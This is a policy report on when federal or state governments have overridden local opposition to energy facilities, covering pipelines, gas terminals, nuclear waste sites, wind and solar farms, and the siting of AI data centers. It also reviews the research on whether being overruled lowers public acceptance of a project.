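PennEast was a planned 116-mile pipeline from northeastern Pennsylvania to New Jersey. FERC approved it in January 2018, and the company went to federal court to take land along the route. New Jersey held an interest in 42 of the parcels, mostly to preserve farmland and open space, and argued that a private company could not sue a state without its consent. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for PennEast, holding that the states had accepted federal eminent domain when they ratified the Constitution and that Congress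 could pass that power on to a pipeline company.

PennEast cancelled the project three months later. The Supreme Court had decided who could take the land, but the company still lacked the wetlands permits and water quality certificate it needed from New Jersey to build. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a project that needs a federal permit and may discharge into a state's waters must get the state to certify that it will meet water standards. If the state refuses on valid grounds, FERC cannot override the refusal.

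FERC approved Mountain Valley, a 303-mile pipeline through West Virginia and Virginia, three months before PennEast, and it also faced years of opposition. But Virginia gave it a water certificate, and the Fourth Circuit unanimously rejected a challenge to that decision in *Sierra Club v. VA Board* (2018). The permits that opponents overturned were mostly federal ones, covering national forest land and endangered species. In 2023 Congress ordered federal agencies, in a debt-ceiling law, to approve the remaining permits and barred courts from reviewing them. The pipeline began carrying gas in June 2024, about six years late and at more than twice the original cost.

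The two projects differed in more than state support. Mountain Valley was mostly finished by 2023, so cancelling it would have wasted billions of dollars, and Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote both parties needed, championed it. But Congress could clear the remaining obstacles with one provision because they were federal. Opponents were still challenging FERC orders involving the company in 2025, in the D.C. Circuit case *Appalachian Voices v. FERC*.

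A state veto can also disappear when politics change. New York repeatedly refused a water certificate for an underwater gas pipeline to New York City while Andrew Cuomo was governor, then approved a revived version in November 2025 under Kathy Hochul. The next month, the U.S. House voted 213–184 for a bill that would end separate state water certificates for interstate gas pipelines and let FERC assess water quality instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Expediting Interstate Gas Pipeline Permitting Passes House* (2025). Supporters of the bill saw those certificates as the main gap in federal control.

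### Gas terminals: exclusive power with exceptions

At a liquefied natural gas terminal, tankers load or unload gas chilled into a liquid. In the early 2000s, companies wanted to build dozens of import terminals, and coastal residents feared fires and explosions. In 2005, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) exclusive power to decide where terminals could go, but states kept their authority under three federal statutes on air, water and the coast. Under the coastal statute, a state with a federally approved coastal plan can object that a project conflicts with the plan, and the developer can appeal to the U.S. Secretary of Commerce.

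Baltimore County used its zoning law to ban a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Sparrows Point, near Baltimore, but in 2008 the Fourth Circuit held that federal law preempted the ban. FERC approved the terminal in January 2009. Maryland then refused the project a water quality certificate because of the dredging it required. The same court upheld that refusal in December 2009, allowing the state to stop a terminal that the county could not.

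Several other projects had FERC's approval but never opened.

| Terminal | FERC approval | Main obstacle | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaver's Cove, Massachusetts | 2005 | The Coast Guard found the river unsuitable for tankers | The company withdrew in 2011 |
| Broadwater, Long Island Sound | 2008 | New York objected under its coastal plan | The Commerce Secretary sided with New York in 2009 |
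| Sparrows Point, Maryland | 2009 | Maryland refused a water certificate | The company never built it |
| Jordan Cove, Oregon | 2020 | Oregon refused a water certificate and objected under its coastal plan | The company cancelled it in 2021 |

Opponents of Weaver's Cove got around FERC by persuading Congress to forbid the demolition of an old drawbridge on the route to the terminal. The drawbridge was too narrow for large tankers. The company proposed using smaller ships that would make more trips, but the Coast Guard rejected that plan. As a result, the First Circuit's 2009 ruling against Rhode Island's coastal agency did little to help the developer.

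The market also helped to end the first three terminal projects. They were meant to import gas, and after about 2008 cheap gas from American shale made imports hard to sell. A state that delayed an import terminal for three years may only have held it up until it no longer made business sense. Jordan Cove would have exported gas, so it is a better example of a state stopping a project that might otherwise have gone ahead, though it had trouble signing up customers.

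Export terminals are also where exclusive federal siting has coincided with the most building. Sabine Pass in Louisiana shipped its first cargo of shale gas in 2016, and by 2023 the United States was the world's largest exporter of liquefied gas. Most of the terminals are in Louisiana and Texas, whose governments issued the state permits and often offered tax breaks. FERC's exclusive power probably saved developers some time and local litigation, but they did not need it to overcome a hostile state. The Gulf terminals are therefore a success for the federal permit system but weak evidence of what happens when Washington overrides a state.

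Maryland provides a closer comparison because it let one terminal project go ahead after stopping another at Sparrows Point. At Cove Point, on the Chesapeake Bay, a company added export equipment to an existing import terminal. Some neighbors protested and environmental groups sued, but county leaders supported the project, which promised a large increase in tax revenue. The terminal began exporting in 2018. The project disrupted the shoreline far less than the Sparrows Point terminal would have, so the different outcomes do not prove that tax revenue was decisive.

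### Yucca Mountain and the waste that stayed where it was

In 1982 the federal government promised to take spent fuel from nuclear power plants and bury it. The law called for a search across several regions and for two repositories, so that no one region would have to take all the waste. In 1987 Congress ended the search, dropped candidate sites in Texas and Washington State, and ordered the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. Nevada had a small delegation in Congress and no nuclear power plants, and people there still call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada" bill.

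The Nuclear Waste Policy Act let Nevada's governor veto the Yucca Mountain waste site but let Congress override the veto by majority vote. Governor Kenny Guinn, a Republican, vetoed the site in April 2002 after President George W. Bush, also a Republican, recommended it. Congress overrode him that July, 306–117 in the House and 60–39 in the Senate. Few American siting disputes have involved such an explicit override. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit rejected Nevada's constitutional challenge to the override but threw out a federal safety standard that covered only the first 10,000 years.

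Nevada still controlled the water permits the project needed, and it refused to grant them. The state also prepared hundreds of technical objections for the licensing hearing. More importantly, Nevada's Harry Reid became Senate majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to stop the project. His administration moved to withdraw the license application, and Congress stopped funding the work.

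In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear facilities, to resume its review of the Yucca Mountain waste repository with the roughly $11 million it had left. The agency's staff finished their safety report in 2015 and found that the design met most requirements, but that the Energy Department still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. The project has stalled since then because it needs billions more from Congress, which courts cannot force Congress to provide.

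By then the government had spent about $15 billion on Yucca Mountain. More than 90,000 metric tons of spent fuel remain at power plants. The government missed its 1998 deadline to start collecting the fuel, so taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages. Nye County, which contains the mountain, has long supported finishing the license review, partly for the jobs and federal payments. The strongest opposition came from the state government and the Las Vegas area, about 90 miles away.

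In 2012 a presidential commission recommended a "consent-based" approach, in which communities, states and tribes volunteer to host a site and negotiate the terms. The Energy Department began such a program and in 2023 gave $26 million to 13 groups to discuss the idea with communities. The program has not yet produced a site. The 1987 law still names Yucca Mountain as the only place the department may consider for permanent disposal of spent nuclear fuel. The department could therefore only ask communities about temporary storage, and a town may doubt that storage is temporary when no permanent site exists.

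Private companies tried to store the fuel without waiting for this program. The NRC licensed a storage site in Andrews County, Texas, in 2021 and Holtec's planned site in southeastern New Mexico in 2023. Both states passed laws to keep the waste out. Texas also sued, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the Texas site's license, ruling that Congress had never authorized the NRC to license private storage away from a reactor.

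The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *NRC v. Texas* in June 2025. It held that Texas could not challenge the license in court because the state had not become a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. The majority did not decide whether the NRC had the authority to issue the license. The federal victory was therefore limited, and a procedural ruling is unlikely to persuade Texans that anyone considered their objections.

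Holtec withdrew from New Mexico a few months later, saying it saw no workable way forward there and would look for a willing state. The court decision had removed a legal threat to its license, and federal law probably preempted much of New Mexico's ban, since only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. But establishing that would have taken years of litigation, and Holtec would then have had to operate for decades in a state whose leaders wanted it gone. Local governments in the area had supported Holtec and owned the land, so in New Mexico too the host community and the state disagreed.

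Private Fuel Storage planned to keep spent nuclear fuel in Utah on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, whose leaders had agreed to a lease. Federal courts struck down Utah's laws against the project, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a license in 2006. But Utah's members of Congress had gotten Congress to create a wilderness area across the planned rail route, and the Interior Department refused to approve the lease. The company gave up in 2012 without storing any fuel.

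The United States has one working deep repository for nuclear waste, near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It opened in 1999 and takes waste from weapons production. Local leaders had sought the repository. Washington still had the final say, but before the site opened, the state had sued and won a role in regulating it and money for roads.

### When did override deliver?

The best predictor of whether a project was stopped is whether it still needed a permit from a state that opposed it. New Jersey, Maryland, New York and Oregon all stopped FERC-approved projects by withholding permits that Congress had deliberately left to them. County zoning was much weaker, as Baltimore County found. Louisiana and Texas had the same water and coastal powers as Oregon but mostly issued the permits, so removing those powers would have changed little on the Gulf Coast.

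Nevada and New Mexico had weaker legal powers over nuclear waste but still won, because the long timeline favored them. A pipeline company raises private money and can finish before the next presidential election if nothing goes wrong. A repository needs new federal money every year for decades, so its opponents can stop it with a single win in Congress. Power line corridors were also vulnerable to delay, because one administration chose them and the next could drop them before any developer applied. Mountain Valley was an exception that survived three presidents, though its owners had already laid most of the pipe.

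Visible local benefits helped less reliably. County leaders at Cove Point, Nye County and the Holtec site were persuaded by jobs and tax revenue, but only Cove Point went ahead. In the two nuclear cases, the benefits went mainly to people near the site, while state officials answered to a much larger population that expected little benefit. Rockies Express is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, because it was built across a great deal of land whose owners got only a one-time payment.

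These cases show whether a facility got built, which is an incomplete measure of whether people accepted it. Surveys and election studies can test acceptance more directly, but how opponents behaved after losing gives some indication. Nevada's governors and senators from both parties never treated the 2002 vote as settling the matter. Opposition to most gas pipelines was narrower and usually faded after construction, though landowners who had no realistic way to stop a pipeline may have gone quiet without accepting it.

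## Does being overruled make people less willing to accept a project?

Being overruled probably makes some of the people who live closest less willing to accept a project, but researchers have not isolated the effect. They have measured how people voted near wind turbines that their councils could not refuse, and whether neighbors thought the planning process was fair. But they have rarely been able to compare a facility that a town accepted with a similar one that a higher government imposed. Most of the evidence comes from wind and solar farms, where a state or province overruled local governments.

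### Votes lost near Ontario's turbines

Ontario's Green Energy Act of 2009 took away municipalities' power to refuse wind farms, while a separate incentive guaranteed developers a fixed price for their electricity. Dalton McGuinty, the Liberal premier at the time, later said leaving the decision to local authorities would have "driven a stake through the heart" of the program. By 2011 the province had signed contracts for about 5,500 megawatts of wind power. Seventy-eight municipalities had passed resolutions against turbines, but the resolutions had no legal effect.

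The political scientist Leah Stokes measured how much of the vote the Liberals lost over this. Her thesis, *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015), which became a journal article the next year, used results from 6,186 voting precincts, averaging about 350 voters each, in the 26 districts where companies had proposed wind farms. She compared how the Liberal vote changed between 2003 and 2011 in precincts with and without turbines. It fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more where a company had proposed a turbine, and by 8 to 10 points more where one was already running. She detected losses up to 3 kilometers away, but not beyond.

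Developers might have chosen places where the Liberals were already losing support. To check, Stokes used wind strength, which helps predict where companies build but should not otherwise affect how people vote. Using this method, Stokes estimated that the Liberals lost about 8 points within 3 kilometers of a proposed turbine, and found no significant difference in the 2003 vote, before the projects.

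The total loss was only about 6,050 votes. The press blamed the turbines when the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority in 2011, but Stokes concluded that the turbines may not have changed the result in any district. Opposition from a small group of neighbors still led the government to freeze new wind projects, even though 90 percent of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region in a 2010 poll.

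Stokes's design shows the effect of turbines more clearly than the effect of losing local control. The 2009 act applied to the whole province, so precincts with and without turbines had lost the same power, and comparing them doesn't measure any anger they shared. People near a turbine may have minded the noise, the view or having had no say, and would have voted the same way for any of these reasons. Separating these motives would require a comparison with similar turbines that councils had approved. Ontario may have had some, because municipalities kept their planning powers until 2009, but her main estimates pool the earlier and later projects.

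She also checked whether the same voters punished the federal Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy. Its losses near turbines were about a quarter as large. Most of these voters evidently knew which government was responsible, but the comparison does not show whether they blamed it for the turbines or for ignoring their councils. In US congressional elections, by contrast, new wind capacity has been associated with gains for Democrats and no average loss for incumbents, though congressional districts are large enough to hide losses among people living near turbines.

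The Ontario override did not last. The Liberals won back their majority in 2014 with the act still in force, then lost badly in 2018 to Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives. Ford's government canceled 758 renewable energy contracts within weeks and repealed the act that December, returning siting powers to municipalities. The loss of local control was only one reason for the repeal. Ford had also campaigned on high electricity prices, against a party that had governed for 15 years. The program had few defenders by then. Hoffmann notes in *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (2020) that it had paid clean technology companies directly but failed to build strong coalitions of support.

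### A province that asked communities to own the turbines

Nova Scotia's main program for community wind power, by contrast, required local bodies such as municipalities, cooperatives or universities to own at least 51 percent of each project from 2010. Walker and Baxter (2017), in *Procedural justice in Canadian wind energy development*, compared residents there with residents in Ontario. They sent surveys to all 1,346 homes within 2 kilometers of a turbine in ten communities and got 240 back (17.8 percent). They also interviewed 54 people, mostly residents.

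| Share of residents who agreed | Ontario | Nova Scotia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I approve of how the project was planned and built | 22.1% | 65.4% |
| The developer used bullying tactics | 30.5% | 8.2% |
| Residents' concerns were adequately dealt with before approval | 17.8% | 34.4% |
| I had ample opportunity to voice concerns | 45.6% | 43.2% |
| Taking part led to meaningful changes | 14.1% | 10.4% |
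| I felt in control of whether the turbines were built | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Local government should have greater decision-making power | 69.1% | 46.9% |

Nova Scotians were almost three times as likely to approve of the process, yet they felt hardly more in control of it and were no more likely to think they had been given a chance to speak. One opponent there complained that residents could talk at meetings, but that what they said "held no weight". A local veto therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap in approval. A share of the profits seems unlikely to explain it either, since only 16.7 percent of the Nova Scotians knew of any opportunity to invest.

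The projects also differed in size. Six of the seven in Nova Scotia had six turbines or fewer, while the Ontario projects averaged 11. *Toolkit for turbines*, a report on wind development in the two provinces, found that support for nearby turbines was three times higher in the Nova Scotia cases, where most developments had one to five turbines. People may simply have preferred smaller wind farms. Walker and Baxter tried to account for project size, but with only ten communities they could not reliably separate its effect from those of ownership, local control and each company's behaviour.

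The last row of the table bears most directly on being overruled. Ontarians, whose municipalities had lost their power over wind farms, were much more likely to want local government to have more say. They may have resented the override, or they may simply have disliked the turbines and thought a council would have stopped them.

### Neighbors of American wind farms

*Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) reports on a much larger survey of people living within 8 kilometers of about 600 US wind projects. The survey collected 1,705 responses in 2016 by phone, web and mail. Its fairness analysis concentrated on the roughly 900 people who had moved in before construction and known the project was coming.

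About 58 percent of these neighbors had a positive attitude toward their local project, and 12 percent had a negative one. Around 41 percent thought the planning process had been moderately or very fair, 22 percent thought it slightly fair or not fair at all, and a quarter did not know. Only 13 percent felt they had personally had a say.

The best predictor of a sense of fairness was whether the developer had been open and transparent. It was two to three times as strong a predictor as whether the community had been able to influence the outcome, for example by changing the number or location of turbines. If that relationship is causal, a state could overrule a town and still leave many residents satisfied, provided the company dealt with them honestly, while residents of a town that kept its full zoning power could still be angry if the company misled them.

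People who thought the process was fair also liked their wind farm more. On a five-point attitude scale, the first statistical model predicts a gap of about two points between similar neighbors who gave the process the highest and lowest possible fairness ratings. In a second model, which also accounts for how the turbines looked and sounded to each person, the gap is about one point. Developer openness and community influence were linked to attitude roughly as strongly in both models. Merely having a say had no measurable link to attitude in either.

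Response rates were below 20 percent, and many respondents were recalling a process from several years earlier. The sample included only completed projects, so it left out places where opponents had won and where feelings may have been strongest. The most important limitation for this question is that the survey did not compare projects that local governments had approved with ones that states had imposed.

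### Why an offer of money can backfire

Developers and governments often offer money when they cannot offer a choice, and a Swiss study is the standard warning about this. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository. They asked residents how they would vote at a town meeting if the federal parliament had picked the village, and 50.8 percent said they would accept the repository. When the interviewers asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, and raising the offer persuaded only one more person.

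Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), argued that payment had crowded out civic duty, because people willing to host the waste for the country's sake did not want to do it for a fee. A second survey, of 206 residents in other possible host communities, showed a smaller drop in acceptance, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

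Critics have offered other explanations. People may take a large payment as a sign that the facility is more dangerous than officials admit, though few of the Swiss respondents said they did. The interviewers also asked the same people twice, so some may have seen the second question as an attempt to buy them off. And the answers were hypothetical. When Wolfenschiessen held a real vote in 1994, with compensation on offer, it accepted the repository. Voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002. As at Yucca Mountain and in New Mexico, the people nearest the site were more willing to accept it than the larger population around them.

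Other tests have had mixed results. In a survey of Nevada residents in the late 1980s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that offering tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year made little difference to support for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. This suggests that payments don't win consent for nuclear waste, but support did not collapse as it did in Switzerland. Carol Mansfield and colleagues argued in *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002) that people often prefer public goods, such as parks or services, to cash.

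In the US survey of wind farm neighbors, Firestone and colleagues found that the 5 percent whose families received compensation had somewhat more positive attitudes, even after accounting for whether they had a turbine on their own land. People who already liked wind power may have been more willing to sign a deal, so the payments may not have caused the difference. But there is no sign that the money made these neighbors less favorable. The Swiss result suggests that payments may reduce acceptance when a facility is frightening, and perhaps when the offer comes after the decision, but it does not show that they generally do.

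### Michigan and New York overrule their towns

Michigan's Public Act 233, passed in 2023 and in effect since November 2024, covers solar farms of at least 50 megawatts and wind farms of at least 100. A developer can seek approval from the state's Public Service Commission if a local government has no ordinance that meets the state's standards, or if it refuses a project that complies with them. Congress tried the same backstop model for power lines, with FERC in the commission's role. The Michigan law lets the state override townships, but landowners still decide whether to lease their land.

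On August 27, 2026, nearly three years after the law passed, the commission approved its first project, Acceleration Solar, a 90-megawatt solar farm covering 870 acres in three townships south of Lansing. Residents had no power to refuse the project, but they got real protections through a settlement. Ibarra (2026), in *Michigan's First State-Sited Solar*, an article on an advocacy site critical of the law, reports that the settlement limits construction noise, lighting and tree clearing, and requires the developer to pay the host communities at least $2,000 per megawatt, or $180,000 in total. At that rate, a 200-megawatt solar farm costing $330 million, such as the one proposed near Zeeland, would bring its hosts $400,000, about 0.1 percent of its cost, in addition to property taxes.

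Local governments kept fighting the law, and dozens of townships challenged the commission's rules for carrying it out. In November 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined their appeal (Jackson, *Michigan Supreme Court upholds renewable energy law over townships' challenge*, 2026). The outcome strengthened the state's position in a separate suit over the solar farm near Zeeland, and that suit went back to a lower court (Leach, *State high court ruling reshapes solar battle*, 2026). Opponents had also tried to put repeal on the 2024 ballot but gathered too few signatures, and Republican legislators introduced repeal bills in 2025. Advanced Energy United's *Defending Michigan's siting and permitting reforms against legislative, regulatory, and legal attacks* (2026) describes the industry's campaign to save the law.

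Carpenter (2026) found in *Some green energy projects struggle in Michigan amid local opposition* that local opposition was still a hurdle for developers in June 2026, despite the override. A month later, municipalities in northern Michigan were still working out what they could do under the law, La (2026) reports in *How the state's law on big renewable energy projects shifts local control*. The developer Ranger Power began presenting a large solar project to local boards there in the spring, met resistance, and turned to the state. By September the project had grown from 300 to 375 megawatts, and a township and a county were looking for legal ways to respond, Milligan (2026) reports in *Officials Consider Legal Options for Proposed Solar Project*. People might reasonably see those early local meetings as a formality.

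New York's override has proved more secure. A 2020 law created an Office of Renewable Energy Siting, which can set aside local rules that it finds unreasonably burdensome in light of the state's climate targets. If the office doesn't decide within a year after an application is complete, the permit is granted automatically. Several towns and bird conservation groups sued over its regulations and lost, including on appeal in 2023. The office had approved more than a dozen projects by 2024, when the legislature extended its authority to major power lines.

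New York may differ from Ontario partly because its governing party depends less on rural voters. The 2020 change also took less authority from towns, because New York had already given a state board the final decision on large power plants in 2011. In both states, the lawsuits and repeal campaigns show that many local officials reject the override. They are much weaker evidence of what residents think, since some residents lease their land for these projects and want them built.

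### Do people call a process unfair because they dislike the result?

Elmallah (2022) notes that many studies have found that people's views of the planning process correlate with whether they accept the turbines. That correlation would appear even if the process made no difference, because someone who hates the view of a wind farm has a reason to call the hearing a sham, whatever happened there.

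Good evidence supports this explanation. Walker and Baxter's interviewees disagreed about the same kinds of open houses, even within a single community, and those who called them a waste of time generally opposed the project. In their survey, the full statistical model accounted for 89 percent of the variation in a combined measure of approval and support. That is extraordinarily high for research on attitudes and suggests that many of the questions were measuring one general feeling about the turbines. In the US survey, the link between fairness and attitude shrank by almost half once the researchers took the turbines' looks and sound into account.

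Experiments can avoid the problem because the researcher assigns both the process and the result. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran many of them for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). A fair process made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. Like the people Tyler interviewed in Chicago, the participants had usually not lost any local power, so the experiments may understate the reaction to an override. Still, the results make it unlikely that process is the main reason neighbors oppose a project.

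This objection applies least to Stokes's result, because she measured votes rather than asking people about fairness. Governments can lose support near facilities they impose, and the loss can continue after construction. But her finding would hold even if those voters cared only about the turbines and not about being overruled.

Only part of the large gap between Ontario and Nova Scotia remained after Walker and Baxter accounted for other factors. Living in Ontario still predicted a lower combined score for approval and support, but the difference between the provinces in approval of the process alone was no longer statistically significant. The Ontario law could still have lowered approval by making residents feel less able to affect the outcome, which was one of the factors Walker and Baxter held constant. That feeling was also the only one of their four measures of fair process that still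 predicted approval in the full model.

The findings on open developers and community influence are somewhat stronger, since in the US survey they held up among people with similar views of wind power and of how their local turbines looked and sounded. But the same person rated both the developer and the wind farm, so disliking the wind farm may have led some people to rate the developer poorly. The evidence doesn't settle which caused which, but it is still worth acting on because companies can be more honest at little expense.

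None of these studies shows that being overruled reduces acceptance beyond the effect of the facility itself. Michigan could provide a better test because townships there still control the siting of solar farms smaller than 50 megawatts. Researchers could survey the neighbors of projects just below and just above that size, before and after approval. A 45-megawatt solar farm looks much like a 55-megawatt one from the road, so the comparison would help separate the effect of being overruled from the effect of the facility. Developers may complicate it, though, by choosing a size to avoid one authority or the other.

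## Who decides where AI data centers go, and what could Washington override?

Towns, counties and states decide where nearly all AI data centers go. As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides local zoning of data centers on private land, though Congress could probably pass one. The president's existing powers are much weaker. He can open federal land, speed up federal permits and help with electricity, but none of these powers clearly lets a developer build on private land over a town's refusal. Section 253 of the 1996 telecommunications law, which some lawyers suggest already limits what towns can do, does not apply to most AI facilities because they process information instead of just carrying it.

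### The approvals a large data center needs

A large project needs several permits from different governments, and a refusal of any one can stop or reshape it.

| Approval | What it settles | Who usually grants it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning | Whether the building may stand there, how tall it may be, how much noise it may make | Town or county board |
| Building and fire permits | Whether the construction is safe | Local building department, under a state code |
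| Water and sewer | How much water the site may use and where the waste goes | Local utility, and often a state agency for large withdrawals |
| Air | Emissions from gas turbines and backup diesel generators | State or local air agency, under the federal Clean Air Act |
| Wetlands | Whether the builder may fill protected wetlands | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, with state water certification |
| Grid connection | When the site gets power and who pays for new lines | The utility, under state regulators, with FERC overseeing interstate transmission |

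How much a town can do depends on what its zoning code already allows. If the code permits data centers in an industrial zone "by right", the town can review only details such as drainage and parking. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, approved many of them this way until it changed its rules in March 2025. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a toolkit from a group critical of the industry, advises local governments to require a conditional use permit instead. The developer then needs the zoning board's permission and must meet its conditions. Those conditions need substantial penalties. Benton County, Arkansas, fines violators of its data center ordinance $1,000, a negligible amount for a company spending a billion dollars.

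State law also limits local governments. Texas gives its counties almost no zoning power. Pennsylvania courts do not let a municipality exclude a lawful land use altogether, and Michigan has a similar rule that applies if someone can show a need for the use. Public Media Network's *What Data Centers Mean for Your Community* (2026) describes officials in the small city of Parchment, Michigan, meeting a university researcher in August to work out what they controlled.

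Places like Parchment are now making more of these decisions. Wiseman (2026), a law professor at Penn State, cites Pew figures showing that 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas, where a county may have one planner or none.

Local governments have much less say over electricity. Counties do not regulate power markets, but they help decide where transmission lines and large customers can go, according to NACo's *US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*. Power can also be harder to get than land. The Congressional Research Service cites PPL, a Pennsylvania utility with more than 13 gigawatts of data center projects in advanced planning in 2025. If developers built them all, PPL expected to be 6 gigawatts short of generation within five or six years.

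### What the new permitting law changed

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting package Trump signed on December 3, does not change local zoning. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) report in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that the vast majority of data centers are on private land and still need state and local approval.

The law does set tighter deadlines for federal environmental reviews and give developers more protection from lawsuits. It also reduces states' power to delay some interstate power lines and to challenge projects over water quality. States had used water quality challenges to stop several pipelines and gas terminals. A town can still refuse a data center, but its state may now find it harder to stop a pipeline that would supply a data center in the next county.

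The law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write the law, estimated that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under earlier policy. Local authorities will get technical help assessing proposed projects.

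A data center needs power lines and often gas, so a law that speeds those up will make more sites practical, including sites where residents object. Opponents of the permitting bill exaggerated when they called it a fast track for data centers, and so did supporters who claimed it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected both descriptions.

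### Could Congress write an override?

Congress would most likely rely on the Commerce Clause, its power to regulate trade among the states. The Congressional Research Service made the argument on September 3, according to a summary by Legis1. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, and data centers perform vital functions for the internet. Congress could therefore directly regulate the design, siting, construction and operation of data centers.

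No court has ruled on that argument. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers wants to rein in data centers*, reports that analysts see the extent of federal authority over data centers as a "legal minefield." Still, a federal siting law would start from a strong position. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules for coal mining on private land and rejected the argument that land use belongs to the states alone. A data center that costs billions of dollars and sells computing across the country is at least as clearly part of interstate commerce as a coal mine.

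Congress would need to state plainly any intent to preempt zoning. In a 2001 case about ponds in an old Illinois gravel pit, the Supreme Court refused to read the Clean Water Act as intruding on the states' "traditional and primary power over land and water use" without a clear statement from Congress.

Congress would also have to decide whether local rules could be stricter than the federal standard. If it set only a minimum standard for noise, a county could adopt a stricter one, as states can under much of the Clean Air Act. If it barred any local rule that differed from the federal standard, the county would have to accept whatever noise Congress allowed, even if residents wanted more protection.

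A broad federal override passed the House by one vote in May 2025 as part of that year's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, argues that the ban would have covered limits on data centers too. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that it would "circumvent" states' authority over data center permits, construction and operation. The bill exempted laws that streamlined zoning or permitting to make AI easier to deploy, but a town might have had trouble tightening its rules. The Senate removed the AI provision by a vote of 99–1.

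### Federal money with conditions

Congress can offer states money on condition that they limit local refusals of data centers. In 1987, the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012, it rejected a threat to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which could exceed a tenth of the state's budget. A state must have a real choice to refuse the money and must know the terms when it accepts.

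Presidents have less freedom than Congress to attach conditions to federal money, because an agency generally can't add conditions that Congress did not authorize. Most of that money also goes to states, so a siting condition would work only if a state agreed to overrule its own towns. Some states have overruled their towns without any federal payment.

Congress can also tell state regulators to consider a policy without ordering them to adopt it. The Supreme Court upheld this method for electricity rates in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). By September, the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Congress could write a similar law asking states to consider standard siting procedures, but states could decline to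 adopt them.

### Building on federal and military land

The president's most direct way to bypass local opposition is to put data centers on federal land. The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and a county can't zone the federal government's own projects. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases that October.

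Companies want to build on other public land too. Groetzinger (2026), in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, counts at least 17 data center campuses and 13 related projects proposed on more than 24,000 acres in six western states. Groetzinger writes for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes these projects. In November, 115 conservation, community and faith groups asked the administration to stop, arguing that it had not settled whether the law allows this industrial use of public land. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed an amendment to ban data centers on public land, but the senators managing the permitting bill left it off their list for a vote.

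Some state law still applies to private companies on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a company mining in a national forest challenged a state permit requirement. The Supreme Court allowed the state to impose environmental conditions, while assuming that federal law would preempt state land use planning there. A county therefore probably could not use zoning to block a data center on such land, but the state could still enforce its air and water rules. Much less state law applies on some military bases, where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction.

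Geography limits this option more than the law does. According to the Pew figures Wiseman cites, most planned data centers are in the South and Midwest, where Washington owns little land. The public land proposals are in Arizona, Idaho, Nevada, Oregon, Utah and Wyoming, and much of the federal land in those states is dry and far from large power lines. The government could buy or condemn private land elsewhere for its own data centers, but Congress would have to authorize and fund it.

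### Federal permits and grid connections

On private land, the president's main power is to speed up federal decisions. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with related equipment and power supplies. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews, simplify wetlands permits, offer federal land and provide financial support.

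An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a county ordinance. How much it helps a developer depends on how many federal permits the project needs, and the Congressional Research Service found that this varies by project. A data center on dry farmland that buys electricity from the local utility may need few or no federal approvals, while one with its own nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

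Authority over grid connections is less clear. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states. A data center is a retail customer, but a very large one may connect directly to the interstate transmission system. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules by the end of April 2026 for connecting customers with loads above 20 megawatts. State regulators objected that connecting retail customers was their job.

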